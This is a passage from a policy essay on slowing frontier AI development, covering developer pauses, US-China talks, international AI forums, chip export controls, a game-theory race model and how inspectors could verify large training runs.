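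The second measure counts the hours that experts have spent trying to break the model, and gives more weight to independent testers with better access. With Mehta's illustrative weights, 1,000 hours by outsiders who can only send the model questions count as 200 at most. The third measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. Controls would also tighten across the industry when capabilities were rising unusually fast, measured over weeks or months rather than the years that bank supervisors use.

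The scoring measures autonomy relative to the most autonomous system, so the scores would not change if every company's models became twice as autonomous together. This is a flaw, because the scoring should detect that kind of shared build-up. There is also no agreed unit for autonomy, whereas bank supervisors can measure capital in money.

Neither CAISI nor the Commerce Department's export office has the legal authority to make companies report AI incidents, so Mehta suggests starting with a voluntary pilot. Politics could also weaken a permanent system. In finance, for comparison, American regulators tightened the process for designating companies as systemically important in 2023, and a 2026 proposal would partly reverse that change.

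### When governments move in weeks

Governments can act fast when they are frightened, and this is the strongest evidence against the pacing problem. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008. Five days later the US Treasury sent Congress a three-page request for $700 billion to rescue the financial system. The House rejected a longer version on 29 September, and the stock market fell sharply. Congress passed a revised bill on 3 October, 18 days after Lehman's failure.

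This was possible because two Treasury officials had written a plan for such an emergency in April, called "Break the Glass". The law was mainly meant to let the Treasury buy bad mortgage assets, but its wording was also broad enough that within two weeks the Treasury was using the money to buy shares in banks instead.

A legislature can pass an enormous law in less than a fifth of METR's doubling time. But Congress acted after the financial crisis had begun, and that law provided money. The rules to prevent another crisis took much longer. Congress passed its main reform in July 2010, and the international committee that sets bank capital standards finished its own in December 2017. Mehta's model for a fast AI warning system took nine years to complete.

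Emergency orders have a similar limit. The Commerce Department needed only three days to block Fable 5, but it had to use an export law written for other purposes, and the order did not establish a testing procedure for the next model. A government that wants to rely on emergency action should at least write an AI version of the Treasury's plan now, specifying the legal powers, the people to call and the conditions for ending the restrictions.

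### Can developers buy governments time?

Companies can slow down without waiting for a law, but many of their employees want government help to do so. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing AI development. They said competition discouraged any company from slowing down alone. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the whole industry to slow down. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to Parekh (2026) in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'*.

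On 30 November, Amodei announced in an essay that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes the essay as a sequel to September's. Anthropic wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment, as Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay.

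Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a much smaller effect. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, modelled the delay and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days.

The estimated delay is short mainly because the estimate assumes research continues while the training run waits. Anthropic's staff can keep testing ideas with the models they have, and the January run can use what they learn. Lifland thinks the model somewhat underestimates the effect. The estimate also depends on the group's assumptions about how quickly AI will take over AI research, and the group's earlier scenario predicted faster progress than has occurred. Still, the delay would probably be much shorter than six weeks under any assumptions in which research continues.

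In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That description and the figure of 2 to 3 days can both be right, because Anthropic may lose a good part of its lead while barely changing when the world has to deal with more dangerous models. The figure also leaves out what Anthropic does with the time. If better security stops a foreign government from stealing the next model, the pause will have helped much more than the figure suggests.

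As an experiment, Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei would like the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are longer than a single wait because each new model triggers another, but they stay modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

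In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers Anthropic's offer of a 14-day waiting period absurdly short. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the offer to slowing down to 85. Lifland views the waiting period more favorably and thinks it would be good practice for longer ones, but he believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development.

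Amodei has argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. That might also be long enough for a law like SAFE to take effect, if Congress passed it promptly. A delay of 126 days would be too short for that, but long enough for several 30-day reviews.

A company's delay helps a government only if officials are ready to use the extra time. Anthropic plans to start training its next model in January, before the Super Intelligence Force's decisions are due in mid-February.

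## Can governments act together before a crisis?

A government that slows its own AI developers can give rivals time to catch up or pull ahead, just as a company can by pausing alone. If the United States made its developers wait a year, Chinese developers who are a few months behind could take the lead. The world might still get the dangerous models, but from another country.

### A race between two countries

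Suppose countries A and B each decide whether to restrain their frontier developers or let them race. The invented numbers below show how much each country values each outcome.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. A gets 4 instead of 3 if B restrains its developers, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to hold back doesn't solve it, because each country gains by breaking its promise.

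Verification can help deter cheating. Suppose both countries agree to restraint, and inspectors have a probability p of catching a secret programme early enough for the other country to start racing too. A cheater gets 4 if it isn't caught in time and 1 if it is, so its expected payoff is 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p. A country that keeps the agreement gets 3, which is more than a cheater can expect if p is above one third.

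The required chance of detection, p, rises with the value of winning the race. If winning is worth 10 instead of 4, a cheater can expect 10 − 9p, and inspectors need about a 78% chance of success. They must also catch cheating quickly, because if a cheater keeps enough of its lead after discovery to end up with more than the 3 it would get by complying, no detection rate is high enough to deter it. Even with perfect inspectors, a country does best to race if it expects its rival to race, so each must believe that the other will join.

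A shared fear of losing control can remove the incentive to race. Suppose each country that races adds 20 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that lowers each country's payoff by 10. A country that races alone now expects 4 − 2 = 2, which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint. If both race, each expects 1 − 4 = −3, whereas a country that holds back while the other races expects 0 − 2 = −2. Each should therefore restrain its developers whatever the other does, and neither needs inspectors. With these payoffs, restraint is the better choice when each racer adds more than 10 percentage points.

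But both have to believe it. If A thinks each racer adds 20 points of risk and B thinks each adds 2, A will hold back and B will race. A then falls behind and, by its own estimate, is still in danger. Scientific assessments can bring the two estimates closer together, so they have some strategic value even when they aren't binding.

Real governments are more complicated than A and B, and they may misread each other. Some China specialists think Beijing cares more about spreading AI through its economy than about being first to superintelligence. If these specialists are right, American officials are preparing for a somewhat different contest from China's.

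### What the existing agreements require

Governments have created many forums on AI since 2023, but hardly any require a government or a company to do anything about a frontier model.

| Forum | Members | Output | Binding duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits, 2023–2026 | 28 countries and the EU at the first, nearly 90 countries and organisations behind the latest declaration | Declarations and company pledges | None |
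| Council of Europe convention | European and other countries that choose to join | A treaty on AI, human rights and democracy | Yes, for countries that ratify it, once it is in force |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | A yearly report | None |
| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all UN members | Meetings planned for 2026 and 2027 | None |
| International AI Safety Report | Over 100 experts, with nominees from more than 30 countries and organisations | Two reports and interim updates | None |
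| Network of testing institutes | Nine countries and the EU | Joint tests and shared methods | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding countries | Founded in July 2026 | No known limits on AI development |

In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed at Bletchley that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In Seoul the following May, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. The EU and 27 countries, not including China, also said they would jointly set thresholds for when a model's risks become severe. They had not agreed on any by the Paris summit in February 2025, where the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement.

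The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026, but it dealt mainly with access to AI and its economic benefits. Summit declarations gained signatures as their safety commitments weakened. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, had not expected a treaty from New Delhi. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he said that coordination can also be informal and that such meetings help it. The report's own history partly supports this, because it grew out of the Bletchley summit.

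The report is the closest thing governments have to a shared estimate of the danger, but the United States declined to back the 2026 edition. In the race model, that matters more than a refusal to sign a summit statement, because a shared view of the risk could make restraint worthwhile even without inspectors.

The UN now has a similar body. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI governance. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity for three years. The panel may inform policy but not prescribe it, and it may not deal with military uses. The Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

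The Council of Europe's convention, open for signature since September 2024, is the only one of these agreements written as a binding treaty on how countries govern AI. It takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council members. Countries that ratify it must make sure their public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but have much more freedom in how they deal with private companies. They may exempt national security, and most research and development falls outside the treaty. The treaty could help a person whom a government algorithm has treated unfairly, but it would not delay the release of a frontier model.

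The network of testing institutes is narrower and more practical. Its members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. When it launched in November 2024, governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content. The institutes have since tested models together, including AI agents working in several languages, partly to find out why two teams get different results from the same model. A common testing method would be very useful to international inspectors, but members don't have to share their findings, and China is not in the network.

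China has meanwhile founded its own organisation. Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia were among the countries that signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that President Xi Jinping presented it as a response to the Global South. He promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years.

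China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes the organisation as a way to shape global rules outside the UN system. Yet the UN Secretary-General attended the signing, and two months later China's foreign ministry still called the UN the "main channel" for AI governance (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). Of the founding members named in these reports, only China has leading frontier developers, so the organisation is better placed to spread AI than to restrain it.

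### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Any agreement that slowed frontier AI would need both the United States and China. They had one modest precedent, from November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Trump and Xi agreed to new talks on AI safety at their summit in Beijing in May 2026. Former American officials told Chow (*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026) that such talks could give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Beijing therefore has as much reason to say little as Washington has to attend. Officials held the first session in September, during a round of trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

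Xi visited Washington later that month, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. Their official texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical except that the American one says "super intelligence" and the Chinese one says "AI". The White House had announced that both sides would use Trump's term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), which also described it as unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

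On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They made no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported.

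Trump and Xi met again for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the official Chinese account, Xi asked for more coordination against AI's security risks and said AI must always stay under human control (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). At the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting that day, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*).

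The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying both that the agreement covers "any military decisions" and that it covers only major military operations. A drone that picks its own target in a small skirmish would break the broad version but perhaps not the narrow one. The Chinese account of the meeting does not mention a military agreement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that by 28 November neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

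The two governments have therefore agreed to talk and warn each other, but on the public evidence neither has given up anything it wanted to build. The warnings could still be valuable. If the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had attacked a Chinese bank instead, Beijing might have mistaken an American company's accident for an American attack unless Washington had quickly sent a believable message. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, only after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. The AI channel could be ready before its first crisis if the two governments settle who will answer it. The presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

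### A test between allies

Cooperation should be much easier between the United States and Britain, which share intelligence and tested Kimi K3 together in July. But in late September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers to stop giving UK AISI new models before release. The companies did not object, according to a Politico report from the time cited in Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), a Russian newspaper article. Anthropic then limited the institute's access to Claude Mythos 5.1.

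The White House wanted American systems secured before developers shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quoted an official who gave a blunter reason for putting American testers first: "Because they're American companies". The security argument has some merit, because if a new model can find flaws in American software, it is sensible to repair the software before more people have the model. But that justifies only a short delay with an end date, and a close ally's testers are not the people most likely to misuse what they find.

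On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) called this a softer stance on international safety work. The reversal took a little over two weeks. The two institutes had only one week to test Kimi K3 before publishing their results, so a two-week delay can use up all the time available for a test before release.

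The quick reversal is encouraging. However, a request from the White House was enough to cut off the best-funded public testers in the world, and Britain had no legal right to object. The request may not have been the only obstacle. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported that Britain was preparing to call for international regulation as the dispute ended. A written agreement with Washington that set a maximum delay would be a smaller goal and directly address what went wrong.

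### Chip controls as action by one country

The United States has acted alone and preemptively to slow China's AI development. Its export controls on AI chips began in October 2022, before anyone had used a frontier model to do serious harm.

A company needs a licence to sell China any chip that exceeds the Commerce Department's performance limits. The rules also apply to many chips made abroad, because foreign factories use American designs, software and equipment. Separate controls cover the machines that make chips. AsiaOne reports that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was the most advanced that China could buy with a licence in November 2026.

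Chinese companies could still rent better chips in other countries. To close this gap, a rule in effect since 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Because the licence applies to the chip, the rule may have a stronger legal basis than the June letter to Anthropic, which depended on treating access to a model as an export.

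The evidence suggests that the controls slow Chinese developers but do not stop them. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all remote access, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). But Moonshot built Kimi K3 under the earlier controls, and the best Chinese models trail American ones by only months, though nobody can observe how far behind they would be without the controls.

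Smuggling also weakens export controls. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Bessent pointed to a shortage of Chinese orders for the H200 and said that China's chips were probably many years behind. The shortage of orders could mean that the controls no longer matter much to Chinese buyers, or that Beijing is willing to accept worse chips for a while to build its own industry.

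Critics argue that the controls make an agreement harder. Chinese commentators say that more curbs will only push their companies towards self-sufficiency, according to Asia Times (2026). Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw the latest curbs as a test of the thaw between the United States and China. If Americans propose joint limits on AI while restricting China's access to chips, Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that safety is an excuse for keeping China behind.

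The November meeting is some evidence against this charge, because Trump and Xi met warmly in Shenzhen on the day the new rule took effect. But the talks required little of either side. In the race model, chip controls reduce what China can gain by racing but don't reward it for holding back. They would do that only if Washington offered to relax them in exchange for verified restraint, and the public accounts of the 2026 summits mention no such offer.

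Export controls may give the United States a longer lead now, but they could make a later agreement harder to check if they prompt China to build a separate supply chain. Inspectors would find it easiest to count AI chips if every country bought them from the same few companies.

### What inspectors could verify

The largest training runs are hard to hide because they need so many chips and so much power. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip introduced in 2022, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. A run of 10^26 operations therefore takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29,000 chips for 100 days. If each chip and its cooling use about 1.4 kilowatts, the site needs about 40 megawatts.

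| Training run | H100 chips for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 × 10^24 operations, like the base model of DeepSeek's R1 | About 950 | 1.3 megawatts |
| 10^26 operations, California's threshold | About 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| 10^27 operations | About 290,000 | 400 megawatts |

A 400-megawatt site needs power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can see. A 40-megawatt site looks like many ordinary data centres, and a 1.3-megawatt site could fit inside an office building. Newer chips need less space and power for the same work, and better methods keep reducing the computation that a given ability requires, so dangerous runs may become easier to hide.

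Satellites cannot show what the chips in a data center are doing. A company can use the same data center to train a model, answer customers' questions or forecast the weather. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips regularly save a record of the model they are training. Inspectors would collect records from a random sample of chips and check that they match the training runs the owner has declared.

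Inspectors can check a small sample of chips. If a secret run uses 1% of a country's chips, the chance that at least one of 300 randomly chosen chips took part is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. In the simple race model, a much lower detection rate is enough to make cheating not worthwhile. But the calculation assumes that nobody can falsify the records and that the country has declared all its chips. If the secret run uses only undeclared chips, this method cannot find it. The middle estimate of chips smuggled in 2024 alone is almost five times the number in the 10^26 run above, although the smuggled chips went to many different buyers.

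Governments could track chips from the factory. A chip can also help prove where it is by answering a signal from a server at a known location. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within five milliseconds must be within 500 kilometres of the server. This check would help catch smugglers, but it would be less effective against a government that has the chip in its own laboratory and can try to extract the secret key the chip uses to identify itself.

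Inspectors could probably confirm today that a country has not built a very large undeclared data centre. To confirm that a declared data centre is obeying a limit on training, they would still need to see secrets that neither the company nor its government wants to reveal. They also could not reliably find a small training run, a stolen copy of a finished model, or improvements that researchers make after the main training. Engineers have designs for some of the missing tools, but no two rival governments have tried a complete system on each other's frontier developers.

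### A treaty, a small group or national law first?

Supporters of a treaty argue that these gaps are a reason to start now, because negotiations take years, as earlier arms control shows, and the largest training runs still need chips that inspectors could count. Transformer quotes Bengio as saying that an agreement is in countries' "rational interest", because each wants the others to follow some rules, as happened with nuclear weapons. Governments could also use the talks to fund verification tools, which no single company has much reason to build.

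A strict treaty would require large concessions from governments. In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, published a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. DeepSeek used more than three times that to train R1's base model. Such a low limit would leave a wide margin for error, but governments would have to give up models like those their citizens already use and inspect fairly small clusters of chips. Neither Washington nor Beijing has shown any sign of accepting those terms. A treaty without inspections would be easier to sign, but a country could secretly break it, as the Soviet Union did when it developed biological weapons after joining a treaty that banned them but did not provide for inspections.

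A small group of countries could act faster than nearly 200 governments. The United States and China have most of the leading developers, and Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands make most of the advanced chips and the machines that produce them. Together, these countries could control the largest training runs. They could begin with easier steps, such as incident warnings and common tests, and add limits once inspectors had shown they could check compliance.

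The objection to a small group is partly about fairness. Xinhua reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI cannot be "governed by a handful of countries". Countries outside the group would face the risks without a say in the rules, and might suspect members of protecting their own companies. Poorer countries joined the Montreal Protocol partly because richer ones paid for them to comply. To address this objection, an AI agreement could similarly offer members access to models and computing power in return for accepting inspections.

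The case for acting nationally first is that a government cannot keep an international commitment it has no power to enforce at home. If the United States agreed to a limit on AI training now, no law would require American developers to obey it. National rules also give negotiators something to copy. The United States banned most CFC sprays nine years before the Montreal Protocol, so by the time of the treaty it knew from experience that the ban was tolerable.

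In the race model, a country that imposes a burdensome rule alone may only hand the lead to its rival. But many safety measures benefit the country that adopts them or burden it very little. Protecting a model's weights from theft helps the United States whatever China does, and a 30-day test before release need not interrupt research. Governments can adopt these measures alone and save negotiations for the ones that would make them lose the lead, such as a cap on training or a long pause.

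National law and diplomacy also depend on each other in smaller ways. Before the US government can warn China of an incident, it must hear of it from the company. But California's law, and New York's from January 2027, require developers to report incidents to state officials, not to the federal government. In October, the President's task force told developers to report security incidents with their models, as The Straits Times noted, but the task force announced no penalty for failing to report.
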